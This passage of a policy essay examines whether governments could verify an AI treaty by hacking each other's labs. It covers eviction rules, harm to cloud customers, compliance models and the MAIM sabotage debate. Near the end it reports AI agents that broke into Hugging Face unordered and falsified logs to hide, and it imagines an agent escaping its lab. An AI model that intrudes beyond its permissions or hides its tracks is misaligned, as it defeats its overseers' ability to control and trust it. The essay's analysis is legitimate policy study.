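If the agreement required notice after an eviction, labs could remove intruders at once and the parties could settle any dispute about interference afterward. The lab's government would tell the other party which network the intruder had been in and when the lab removed it. The other party could then say privately that the intruder was its verifier. The Standing Consultative Commission is a reasonable model, since its rules kept proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the Senate committee that this had made the exchanges fairly candid. Requiring notice before an eviction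 would be a mistake, because if the intruder was stealing for the other government, it could rush to take more before the lab removed it.

To give notice, the verifier must admit to the hack and reveal which lab it suspects. The process is also slow. Under the dispute procedure in MIRI's draft, a government has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 10,000 chips would pass the draft's limit on training runs in about three days. A lab could therefore evict the verifier and finish a forbidden run before its government's explanation was due.

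One way to identify verifiers would be a registry, where each verifier deposits a fingerprint of its hidden software with an independent body. A lab that found suspicious software would send in its fingerprint and learn whether it belonged to a verifier, while the verifier's other software stayed secret. This works poorly against a government that tests every file on its networks until it finds all the verifiers' software. It also does nothing for a verifier who uses a stolen password and leaves no file. Someone who stole a verifier's software could use it to pass as a verifier.

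The registry would need a trustworthy keeper. The body that MIRI's draft creates could not fill that role because it must pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering, so China would receive any American list of hidden software in Chinese labs.

SALT II suggests a more reliable way to mark a verifier. It let each side use up to sixteen airplanes other than bombers to test long-range cruise missiles, but these had to have "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features connected to their function, so a painted stripe would not have been enough. The equivalent in a network is an account that can read job records and nothing else. A thief who stole it would get only job records, so the lab could safely leave it alone. But someone has to create that account, and if the lab did, the verifier would no longer be hacking.

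The most workable pair of rules that a lab could follow without the verifier's help is an exemption for ordinary security practice and a duty to give notice after an eviction. Together they would protect labs reasonably well, but the verifier would get little more than a promise that the host would not single it out.

### Five cases

If a treaty repeats the SALT wording and no party has consented to hacking, none of the following acts would breach the non-interference clause, at least between governments that disagree about whether hacking is lawful. The ban on deliberate concealment should not apply either. The verdicts in the table instead assume that the treaty protects a verifier who reads job records.

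| What the lab does | What it changes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Patches its software on the usual schedule | Its own defences, against everyone | Neither |
| Evicts an intruder it has just detected | The collector | Interference, but unintended if the lab could not tell who it was |
| Evicts an intruder just after an inspection request | The collector, at the moment it matters most | Interference, probably intended |
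| Moves work to an isolated network | What the collector can see | Deliberate concealment if the aim is to hide the work, otherwise neither |
| Leaves the intruder in place and feeds it false data | What the collector reports | Deliberate concealment, and arguably interference |

Routine patching is the easiest case to defend, although on Koplow's reasoning about exploding satellites in orbit, a patch that happened to shut out a verifier might count as interference, because the effect is the same whether or not the lab intended it. But a government can do without blowing up satellites, whereas a lab that stopped patching would soon have its most valuable files stolen.

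Evicting a verifier after detecting it interferes with access that the treaty protects. But if the lab's team could not tell the verifier from a thief and treated it as it would any other intruder, the sensible response is a private notice and a new attempt at access, not an accusation. The eviction would be a breach if the lab knew it was removing the verifier, as a message from its security chief saying "this is the treaty team, get them out" would show.

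When a lab evicts an intruder after an inspection request, the timing is the main evidence of concealment. MIRI's draft gives the host 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. During that time other parties may watch the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles that leave it, but the draft provides no way to see whether anyone inside is deleting files. A verifier already in the network could see that, unless the lab evicted it. The eviction could also be innocent, since a company expecting foreign inspectors may well check its network for spies first. Drafters could allow for both possibilities by letting the lab cut off a suspicious account during the 24 hours but requiring it to preserve a complete copy of the logs. A lab that also deleted its logs would be concealing evidence, whatever its reason for the eviction.

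If a lab moves its work to a network with no outside connection, the intruder's software keeps running but has nothing left to report. This is the digital equivalent of covering a missile silo. Isolation is also one of the best ways to protect model weights, and the result looks the same whatever the lab's reason. The dispute over the Minuteman shelters suggests a compromise in which the lab could isolate the weights and training code but keep the job records where the verifier can read them. If the lab insisted on moving the records too, its claim to be worried only about theft would be harder to believe.

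False data are worse for a verifier than losing access, because a verifier that loses access knows it can no longer see, while one reading planted records may report that all is well. Editing the job records that the treaty lets a verifier read is plainly deliberate concealment. It may also be interference, since it resembles spoofing a satellite, though the unsettled status of spoofing makes that harder to argue. Security teams also commonly set up decoy servers with tempting files to catch thieves rather than verifiers. If the treaty confined a verifier to job records, a verifier that strayed into such a decoy would be at fault. Under that treaty, a lab could set up a decoy full of fake model weights, but it would have to tell the other government about any decoy containing fake job records.

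## Harm to cloud customers and third countries

Many AI labs rent their chips from cloud providers that also serve hospitals, banks and government offices. An intrusion meant to check one lab can harm these other customers, who have nothing to do with the treaty.

A cloud provider separates its customers mainly with software. An identity system decides who may log in and what they may open, while management software assigns machines to customers and records how much they use. The provider also installs its suppliers' updates on many machines at once. An intruder who controls the identity system, the management software or the updates can often reach customers it has no interest in. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of American officials and private experts, warns that an attacker who compromises a provider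 can quickly get into a position to compromise its customers.

A verifier would still have a good reason to target the provider rather than the lab's account. Breaking into the account would endanger few outsiders, but the lab can edit the job records it keeps there. It can't easily edit the provider's bills and usage logs, which are in systems that serve all of the provider's customers.

Those systems may also be in another country. Suppose a Chinese lab rents 5,000 chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean company that also hosts an Indonesian bank. An American agency that hacks the company's management software to check on China has entered a computer in Malaysia, and a mistake there could stop the bank's payments in Indonesia. The treaty might not include any of the three Southeast Asian countries.

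### Four cases of collateral harm

In 2020 Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service reached American government networks through SolarWinds, a Texas software company whose Orion product monitors computer networks. According to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), an audit for the US Congress, the hackers hid malicious code in Orion updates that customers could download from late March to early June. The code stayed dormant for about two weeks, then sent information about each customer's systems to the hackers, who used it to decide which customers to pursue.

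SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tainted update and that the hackers compromised fewer than 100. An official counted nine federal agencies among the victims. The other customers may have lost no data, but anyone who had installed the update had to find and remove a foreign back door. GAO notes that the hackers' purpose was mainly espionage, but that they could have carried out far more destructive operations.

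The intruders in the Microsoft Exchange case were much less selective. Exchange Server is email software that organisations run on their own machines, so this was not a breach of a cloud provider, but it shows what happens when many organisations share a flaw. Hackers began using several flaws in January 2021, before Microsoft had a fix. They installed web shells, small programs that let an outsider control a server even after the owner fixes the original flaw. The American government attributed the operation, with high confidence, to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security.

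Official figures for the damage differ because they measure different things. Microsoft thought about 400,000 customers were at risk. The British government's *UK and allies hold Chinese state responsible* put the number of affected servers at over a quarter of a million, which may include vulnerable servers that nobody entered. The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) gives the narrowest figure, tens of thousands of computers and networks compromised before Microsoft released its fix. Most victims were private and faced significant clean-up costs. None of these figures shows how many victims China had wanted to spy on.

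A government with a permissive view of foreign espionage may still object strongly to the way it is done. In 2021, three Canadian ministers condemned the "indiscriminate exploitation" of Exchange servers and said it had put several thousand Canadian entities at risk (Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on China's cyber campaigns* (2021)). A year later, Canada declared that cyber espionage does not breach territorial sovereignty.

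After Microsoft announced the flaws on 2 March and issued a fix, more hacking groups began using them against servers whose owners had not installed the fix, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server*. Microsoft said that 92% of customers had applied the fix by the end of March. If that share holds for all 400,000 customers at risk, 32,000 were still exposed.

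Hundreds of web shells remained on American computers at the end of March. With a court's permission, the FBI sent a command through one hacking group's web shells that made each server delete the shell. The operation showed that people other than the hackers who installed a back door can use it. It did not fix the flaw or remove any other malicious software, and it covered only computers in the United States.

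The 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key is a closer parallel to hacking a cloud provider for verification. Providers use signing keys to produce tokens, which show that a user has logged in. A hacking group with ties to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for personal accounts and had meant to retire in 2021. Because of a separate flaw, business email accounts also accepted tokens signed with it. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the hackers could open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, anywhere in the world.

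The hackers opened mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. Their victims included the commerce secretary and the American ambassador to Beijing, so they seem to have chosen people who worked on relations with China. They left almost all other customers alone, but those customers had little means of confirming that. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid for a premium service that recorded access to mailboxes. Most other victims could learn of it only from Microsoft. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key, and still didn't know nine months later.

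The fourth case involves the United States and Britain, and its figures come from leaked documents, not an official report. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA and Britain's GCHQ had tapped the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centers. Statewatch's *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* quotes the Post as saying that the agencies copied entire data flows, although the NSA did not keep everything. The links gave the agencies access to hundreds of millions of accounts, including Americans' (DW's *NSA 'hacked Google, Yahoo data'* (2013)). In 30 days NSA collectors processed and sent back 181,280,466 records, some showing who had emailed whom and others containing text, audio or video, according to Vermont Public's *NSA has broken into Google and Yahoo data centers* (2013). The White House would neither confirm nor deny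 the report, and nobody has published the number of people the agencies were investigating.

| Case | Whom the intruders pursued | Whom else they exposed | When they narrowed their search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Fewer than 100 customers | Most of the nearly 18,000 customers that could have received the update | After planting the back door |
| Microsoft Exchange | No official figure | Tens of thousands of compromised computers and networks | Little sign that they did |
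| Signing key | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | Essentially every other Exchange Online account | Before opening mailboxes |
| Google and Yahoo links | No official figure | Hundreds of millions of accounts | After copying the data |

A verifier could defend the signing-key method most easily, because the hackers read so little that was irrelevant to them. But the method also gave them the most power over other customers. A treaty that limited only what a verifier may copy would not address the danger to those customers.

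### Recent cases

In some recent cases, hackers have used data stolen from one organisation to help compromise another. *Russian cyber-espionage group used stolen cloud data to hack into organizations* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a group that American authorities have linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. In late 2025 the group took over an administrator's account at an American organisation, downloaded the entire cloud drive and the staff directories, and used them to help compromise a second organisation. It stayed for several months and found ways back in after the victim changed its passwords.

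In October 2026 the FBI said that hackers linked to a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, had stolen email in Southeast Asia and run a portal that gave third parties access to it (The Hacker News' *FBI Says China-Linked Hackers Ran Portal Giving Third Parties Access* (2026)). A verifier that copied a cloud provider's files would have to keep third parties from getting them, since a collection of confidential files attracts other hackers.

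A breach of the US Air Force's cloud system in November did not affect critical or classified systems (Associated Press, *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System*, 2026). Keeping sensitive work on separate systems can limit the damage, though small customers rarely have that choice. For AI, the closest case is July's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform many developers share, but no state ordered it.

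### What hosts and bystanders could claim

Malaysia would have the clearest complaint in the example of the Chinese lab, because the servers are on its territory and it never consented to the hacking. Secretly copying one lab's records might be lawful under the de minimis approach. But if the provider had to shut down its management software for every customer to remove the intruder, the harm in Malaysia might no longer be trivial.

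The verifier may not know which country it has entered, because cloud providers spread data across many sites. Outsiders may not know either. Barton Gellman, who helped report the Google and Yahoo story, said he did not know where the agencies had tapped the links (PBS's *NSA use spying laws to tap into Yahoo, Google traffic*). A government would find it hard to protest without knowing whose territory was involved.

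A hosting state also has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the damage that mines in its waters did to British warships, because Albania must have known of the mines and gave no warning. Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace, and the version that UN experts included in their 2015 list of norms is voluntary.

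The European Union relied on that norm after the Exchange intrusions. In a declaration reproduced in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om Kina* (2021), it assessed only that the activity had come from Chinese territory, and it urged Beijing to take "reasonably available and feasible steps" to investigate and deal with the activity. This let the EU complain without proving that the Chinese government had ordered the intrusions.

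The duty could hinder a verifier, because hackers often work through servers in other countries. Storm-0558 sometimes used servers near its targets, probably to blend in. If Malaysia learned that an American agency was using Malaysian servers to hack a lab in China, China could ask Malaysia to stop it. But the duty would not let the treaty's parties hack a data center in Malaysia just because Malaysia tolerated large training runs. Malaysia would have made no promise to limit them, so a run's size alone would not violate the parties' rights.

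The legal protection of bystanders' privacy depends on which government is spying. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bars arbitrary interference with privacy, but the United States maintains that the covenant does not bind it towards people outside its territory, and China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a different treaty, held in 2023 that people living abroad could complain about Britain's interception of their communications in Britain. The Indonesian bank's customers might therefore have rights against a British verifier that they could not enforce against an American or Chinese one.

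Domestic oversight has a similar gap. The secret court that supervises American intelligence had no oversight of the tapping because it took place abroad, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google 'outraged' by NSA targeting of international data centers*. The NSA could already search some of the two companies' data under court orders, but this evidently did not stop it from tapping their data without court supervision.

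A customer seeking compensation would face two further obstacles. The International Law Commission's articles require a state to make full reparation only for injury caused by its wrongful acts, so they require no payment if the intrusion was lawful. The customer's government would also have to show that the intrusion caused the loss. If the Indonesian bank lost money to criminals who had found the verifier's back door, the verifier could blame the criminals, or the provider for fixing the flaw late.

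A satellite photograph normally raises none of these problems. Photographing a missile base and the farm beside it leaves the farmer with nothing to repair and gives other intruders no way in. Satellites occasionally harm third parties when they fall to Earth, but a 1972 treaty requires the launching state to pay for damage on the ground, whether or not it was at fault. In 1978 a Soviet naval reconnaissance satellite with a nuclear reactor on board scattered debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. No equivalent rule covers cloud customers who have to repair their systems after a state hacks them.

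### Limits a verifier could accept

A government that wanted other countries to tolerate its hacking could promise to avoid the most harmful methods. Under the voluntary 2015 UN norms, states should take reasonable steps to protect supply chains and encourage responsible reporting of security flaws. A treaty could make these norms binding, but the parties would also want some way to detect violations.

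A ban on supply-chain compromise would probably hinder a verifier least, since the verifier would be interested in a few dozen labs and cloud providers, not thousands of customers. The ban should cover changes to any software that other customers receive, including the provider's own management software. Violations would be fairly easy to discover because the evidence would be on many machines in many countries. Even so, a security firm first found evidence of the SolarWinds operation in November 2020, about eight months after the tainted updates became available, and investigators then had to work out who was responsible.

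A promise not to weaken shared security would be harder to keep. It would rule out stealing signing keys, planting back doors in identity systems and undermining encryption, which are some of the best ways into a provider's records. Violations could also go unnoticed, because copying a key leaves the original in place. Microsoft learned of its stolen key only because the hackers used it on a customer who was paying for detailed logs. Drafters could add a narrower rule that any software a verifier leaves behind must give access only to the verifier and delete itself after, say, thirty days. Anyone who found the software could check its code against the rule.

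Requiring the verifier to delete unrelated data is sensible, but nobody outside the agency could check that it had done so, because it can't prove that no other copy exists. The parties would do better to limit what the verifier may copy in the first place. If it could take only one lab's job records, a provider with good logs might notice when it took a hundred customers' files. The method used on the Google and Yahoo links would violate such a limit even if the agencies had deleted nearly everything afterwards.

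Reporting flaws has some precedent. In 2021 the NSA found more vulnerabilities in Exchange Server and told Microsoft about them "rather than withholding them", as the White House put it. But a verifier would face a harder decision. Microsoft was an American company in the middle of a crisis, and reporting the flaws helped protect American networks. A verifier that reported a flaw would be closing its own way in, and an American agency that reported one to a Chinese software company would also be telling Beijing how it had been getting into Chinese networks.

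The parties could allow a delay in reporting, perhaps 90 days after the first use of a flaw. But other hackers might find the flaw in that time, and publishing a fix puts customers who are slow to install it at risk, as the Exchange case showed. Software companies could say which flaws a government had reported, but not which ones it had kept. The parties could enforce the rule only when someone caught the verifier using a flaw that it should already have reported.

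Compensation does not need the same trust, but it requires somebody to admit responsibility. If 18,000 customers each spent $10,000 (an invented figure) cleaning up after a tainted update, the total would be $180 million, and they would have to know which government to claim it from. A common fund, with contributions from both parties, could pay victims without naming the intruder. But unless the fund investigated who was responsible, it would also pay for criminals' break-ins. A verifier that paid only part of the cost of its mistakes would also have less reason to be careful.

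Cloud providers are best placed to check most of these limits, since in 2023 only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that providers give every customer basic audit logs at no extra charge, which would also help customers check for themselves. But the logs that show whether a verifier has stayed within its limits would also expose the verifier, and the provider would then remove it. After the Post's story, Google said it was "outraged" and had been extending encryption to more of its links (IEEE Spectrum's *NSA intercepts links to Google, Yahoo data centers*). A verifier that let anyone check its promises would have to accept often losing its access.

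## Arguments that tolerated hacking would steady or inflame rivalry

A government might accept the damage that hacking does to cloud customers and third states if openly tolerating the hacking made the rivalry between the two AI powers safer. Strategists disagree about whether open tolerance would calm the two governments or alarm them.

### The case for letting each other look

A government that can't see what its rival is building tends to plan for the worst. Suppose a Chinese company buys 100,000 AI chips and says little about them. American planners must allow for the possibility that all the chips are training one very powerful model, and they may hurry their own labs in response. If American hackers read the company's computing logs and found that 90,000 of the chips were answering customers' questions, the planners could relax. Chinese hackers could learn the same kind of thing about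 American labs, so neither government would speed up its own work to compete with a project that didn't exist.

Tolerated hacking might also deter cheating, since a lab that expects spies in its scheduler can't count on hiding a large training run there. And it could make a treaty possible between governments that refuse to admit foreign inspectors. The Washington and London naval treaties limited the great powers' large warships between the world wars without any inspections. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), governments relied on spies and press reports instead, which was good enough because battleships took years to build and were very hard to hide.

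AI training is much easier to hide than a battleship. The article *Dual Use Deception* argues that when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections before they can agree on limits. This strengthens the argument for hacking, because satellites can't distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

But spying calms a government only if it finds something reassuring, such as job records that show a rival well under the limit. Records that show the rival a week away from finishing the world's most capable model could push the government into a rash decision. Finding no violations is also little comfort if a cheater would use a separate network.

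### Why an intruder alarms a government even when it only reads

A security team can rarely tell whether an intruder came to read or to sabotage. It assumes sabotage because the lab could lose its model if the team guesses wrong.

Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cybersecurity, described a "cybersecurity dilemma." It is a version of the security dilemma, the idea in international relations that what one state does to protect itself makes others feel less safe. A state that wants warning of an attack breaks into a rival's networks before any crisis, because getting in takes months. When the rival finds the intruders, it can't tell whether they came for warning or to prepare an attack, so it breaks into the first state's networks in turn. Both governments may have acted defensively, but each now has the other's hackers in its networks.

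American officials tried to distinguish spying from preparation for attack in two Chinese hacking campaigns. Hackers known as Salt Typhoon entered American telecommunications companies, took call records and reached systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. Officials treated this as espionage, since any intelligence service would want to know whom American officials call. Hackers known as Volt Typhoon hid in the networks of utilities and transport operators, which hold few secrets. American agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was securing access so that China could disrupt those services in a crisis or war. China denied responsibility for both campaigns.

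The agencies inferred the hackers' purpose largely from their choice of target. A hacker who stays in a water company's network for years is probably not there for information. But the same reasoning fails for an AI lab, because the scheduler contains the records a verifier needs and is also the program a saboteur would use to ruin a training run. And although Salt Typhoon was only espionage, Washington still imposed sanctions on a Chinese company that it linked to the campaign.

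### Why monitoring can prevent the treaty it is meant to serve

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often be better off agreeing to limits. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model to explain why they seldom do. In the model, one state may secretly arm while the other watches it. Each attempt to arm costs money and succeeds with some probability, and if an attempt does not succeed at once, the watching state has some chance of noticing it. The watching state rewards compliance with better terms in other disputes, and stops doing so when it discovers cheating.

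Fear of cheating alone can't explain why treaties are rare, because a state could always prove its compliance by letting in enough inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring were perfect and revealed nothing else, two states could make a deal however tempting it was to cheat. Each would discover the other's cheating immediately and could respond as quickly as it would have without a treaty, so it would lose nothing by signing.

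The obstacle is that monitors learn about more than compliance. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter the watched state from cheating, but not so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If it is severe, no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

Iraq is one example. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the security office that both concealed weapons and protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to fear inspectors even when he had no weapons to hide. Many American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding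 weapons.

Coe and Vaynman distinguish agreements that need the watched state's help from "closed" deals, which rely on spies, eavesdropping and satellites. A closed deal avoids the trade-off between transparency and security, because the spying would happen without a treaty too. Hacking seems to belong in this group, but if a government tolerates it and stops pressing its labs to remove foreign intruders, the intruders stay longer and read more than they otherwise could. The watched state then takes on some of the risks of admitting inspectors, but cannot limit where the intruders go.

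Vaynman applies the trade-off to new technologies in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). She asks how far a technology lets a state monitor without help, whether it makes violations or unrelated secrets easier to conceal, and whether it offers "demonstrable control", meaning the watching state can limit what it collects and prove it has done so. A camera with a fixed view does well on control, but a human inspector does worse because the host can confiscate the inspector's notes but can't check what the inspector remembers.

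Hacking works well for monitoring without help, but an intelligence agency would find it very hard to show that its hacking stays within limits. To prove that its software could read only job records, the agency would have to show the software to the lab's government, which could then search for it on every other network in the country. Concealment is harder to judge, since encryption that protects a lab's model weights can also hide a forbidden training run.

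Vaynman's discussion of weapons factories that use networked 3D printers is the closest parallel to the AI case. A state that could hack a rival's printers might feel sure enough of detecting cheating to accept a treaty without inspectors. But she warns that cyber access "often blurs the line between espionage and manipulation", so the rival may refuse to negotiate about anything it makes with vulnerable printers. If she is right, openly tolerated hacking could lead a government to refuse limits on AI altogether. Her example is hypothetical, though, and no government has yet faced this choice in an arms control negotiation.

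### A cheater's choice in numbers

Coe and Vaynman's condition for compliance shows how toleration could help or hurt. Leaving out the model's discount for payoffs that come later, a state complies if

[p + d × (1 − p)] × R ≥ p × G − C

Here p is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds immediately, d is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and R is the reward for staying in the treaty. G is the gain from successful cheating, and C is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. The state loses its reward if its rival catches it, and also if it succeeds, because in the model success makes the new capability visible.

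Suppose p is 20% and, in whatever units a government uses, G is 100, C is 5 and R is 30. The temptation is 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15. Suppose also that foreign hackers detect cheating 20% of the time when labs evict them and 50% of the time when governments tolerate them.

Toleration also lets the hackers steal more secrets. Coe and Vaynman model this kind of harm as a weaker position in a later conflict. A simpler method subtracts the extra loss from R, assuming the extra theft would stop if the treaty collapsed. All the numbers are invented.

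| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Loss from extra stolen secrets | Expected loss from cheating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs evict hackers | 20% | 0 | 10.8 | Cheats |
| Tolerated hackers take only job records | 50% | 0 | 18 | Complies |
| Tolerated hackers take some secrets | 50% | 5 | 15 | Indifferent |
| Tolerated hackers take many secrets | 50% | 10 | 12 | Cheats |
| More skilled hackers take many secrets | 90% | 10 | 18.4 | Complies |

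A state that would otherwise cheat complies when hacking is tolerated, provided the hackers take only job records. Once the watched state loses 10 from the theft of other secrets, a third of what the treaty is worth to it, cheating is attractive again even though detection is more than twice as likely as before. Better hackers could still deter cheating at somewhat higher losses, but if the loss exceeded 15, the state would cheat even if detection were certain, because it would have too little of the treaty's value left to lose.

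The watching government also has to be willing to stay in the treaty. If its hackers copied the rival's best model, that government might do better by leaving the treaty and building on the stolen model. The watched government would foresee this and start evicting hackers, whether or not it planned to cheat.

The calculation makes hacking look better than it is in one respect, because the model leaves out false alarms. A state that expects punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply.

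### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known plan for stabilizing AI rivalry by hacking involves sabotage as well as spying. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would not try to build superintelligence. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

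Their example of an escalation ladder starts with espionage against AI developers' messages, devices and buildings. The next step is covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants follow, and then physical attacks and wider hostilities. They place the theft of model weights with covert sabotage, although copying weights damages nothing. A verifier who went beyond job records and copied the weights would therefore have moved up the ladder from espionage to covert sabotage.

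The plan depends on spies being able to hack into AI projects, notice dangerous ones and find their weak points. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy, and write that an unpatched flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough at most AI companies. They compare the arrangement with the ABM Treaty, which kept each superpower vulnerable to the other's missiles, and suggest formal understandings against fortifying large data centers. But they also want labs to protect model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. A lab can't easily keep thieves out while staying open to spies, because both can use the same flaws.

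*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a standoff based on threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and has enough ability to disrupt them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, deterrence would rest on threats to fire missiles at data centers, which would be dangerously unstable. Both arguments give governments a reason to tolerate some intrusion. In both, however, peace depends on poor security at AI labs, and the labs have strong commercial reasons to improve it.

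For treaty verification, MAIM's main drawback is that it would make intelligence collection a preparation for sabotage. If the agency that reads a lab's job records would also use them to decide which cooling system to attack, the lab's government has to treat the reading as the first step of an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues partly recognize this problem and want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that no state has to decide whether to attack based on espionage alone.

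### The critics and the replies

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) were among the first to examine the proposal, in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to them and several others in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

The most damaging objection comes from Rehman and colleagues, who point out that a government loses about as much by halting an AI program as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to halt. If a program is worth 100 to a government and has a 10% chance of surviving sabotage, continuing has an expected value of 10, minus the remaining cost of running the program, while stopping is worth nothing. David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, also doubts that sabotage would hurt a determined state enough to deter it.

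Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would be useful even if the rival kept going. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, and a refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They add that few governments would pursue superintelligence regardless of the consequences. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to slow a rival down, but it is weaker than the claim that the rivalry would settle into a stable standoff.

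The critics also worry about mistakes. Rehman and colleagues warn that bad intelligence could lead a state to attack too early, and Jason Ross Arnold thinks sudden jumps in capability could catch governments off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, and that clear warnings and more transparency would reduce them. Their reply is reasonable, and the point about transparency is also the best argument for tolerating intelligence collection, because a government that already intends to attack dangerous projects is less likely to hit a harmless one if its spies can see what the project is doing.

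Verification might also take too long. Abecassis argues that once AI systems were designing their own successors, they might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put this at months to years. Nobody knows who is right, but a verifier that needs months of job records to add up the pieces of a divided training run would be too slow on Abecassis's timetable.

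In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states could reliably retaliate or work out who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this objection judges MAIM by the rules of nuclear deterrence, which needs retaliation and therefore a known culprit, whereas the prospect of sabotage from anyone can deter a state from starting a project. That is true of the decision to start, but after an attack the victim would still look for somebody to blame. A foreign verifier with software in the scheduler would be the obvious suspect, even if a third country had done it.

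RAND researchers have since suggested alternatives to MAIM. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry better able to withstand disruption. A lab that followed this advice would presumably try to keep foreign hackers out, whereas MAIM works only if they can get in.

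A last difficulty is specific to cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, but a government that shows how it would break into a lab lets the lab close the hole. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, call this the signaling paradox, and cite the observation that cyber weapons are "better used than threatened". The paradox is milder for spying. Tax inspectors deter fraud without revealing which returns they will check, and a lab could be deterred by knowing that spies were probably in its network, even if it didn't know which account they used.

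### What AI hackers changed in 2026

Bahrami and colleagues argue that cyberattacks have so far been limited mainly by people, because human teams can develop only so many targets, write only so many exploits and run only so many campaigns at once. These limits hinder espionage less than attack. The hackers who took American personnel records needed to succeed only once, but an army that relies on a cyberattack needs it to work at a particular hour, and then to work again. If AI agents remove the human limits, they write, attacks could come faster than victims can repair the damage, making temporary outages effectively permanent.

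The argument is largely conceptual, and its authors include people whose companies build AI hacking tools or sell protection against AI attacks. But events since its publication, notably July's break-in at Hugging Face, have given it some support.

AI systems that are better at hacking would affect both sides of the numerical example. An agency could continuously read the records of every declared data center, which would raise the chance of detecting violations, but it could also search the rest of those networks for secrets. Defenders would have less time between finding an intruder and suffering harm, so leaving an apparent verifier in place would be riskier.

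The Hugging Face agents, which had no orders to attack the company, tried to hide by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Security teams now have to ask whether anyone directed an intrusion, as well as which government or criminal gang it might have been. Toleration makes this harder, because the target has to recognize which intrusions are the kind it has decided to accept. If an agent escaped from an American lab and began reading job records at a Chinese one, Beijing might take it for a verifier and leave it alone until it did something worse. A government whose hackers were caught sabotaging a training run could also blame a runaway agent.

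The US–China channel for AI incidents has no obvious category for hacking done to verify a treaty. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents are either accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks that use AI. Such hacking would be deliberate but not meant as an attack. Washington also might not know whether an intrusion in Shanghai had come from its own spies or from a company's agent unless American companies had to report such incidents.

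### When one side hacks better

Giving both governments the same permission to hack each other's labs benefits the better hacker much more. In the numerical example, suppose Country A's hackers detect cheating 50% of the time and take secrets worth 4, while Country B's hackers detect it 20% of the time and take nothing extra. B's expected loss from cheating is 0.6 × 26 = 15.6, just above the temptation of 15, so B complies. A's expected loss is only 10.8, so A cheats. B would have little reason to sign a treaty that deters only its own cheating and exposes its secrets to A.

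AI could widen the gap between rivals' hacking abilities. The country with the most capable models may also have the best automated hackers and defenders, which would make the labs most worth watching the hardest to get into. A rival could partly make up for this in the United States, where it can learn a good deal about labs from company announcements, job advertisements and the press. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how American and Chinese hacking abilities compare, and an advantage could disappear with the next generation of models.

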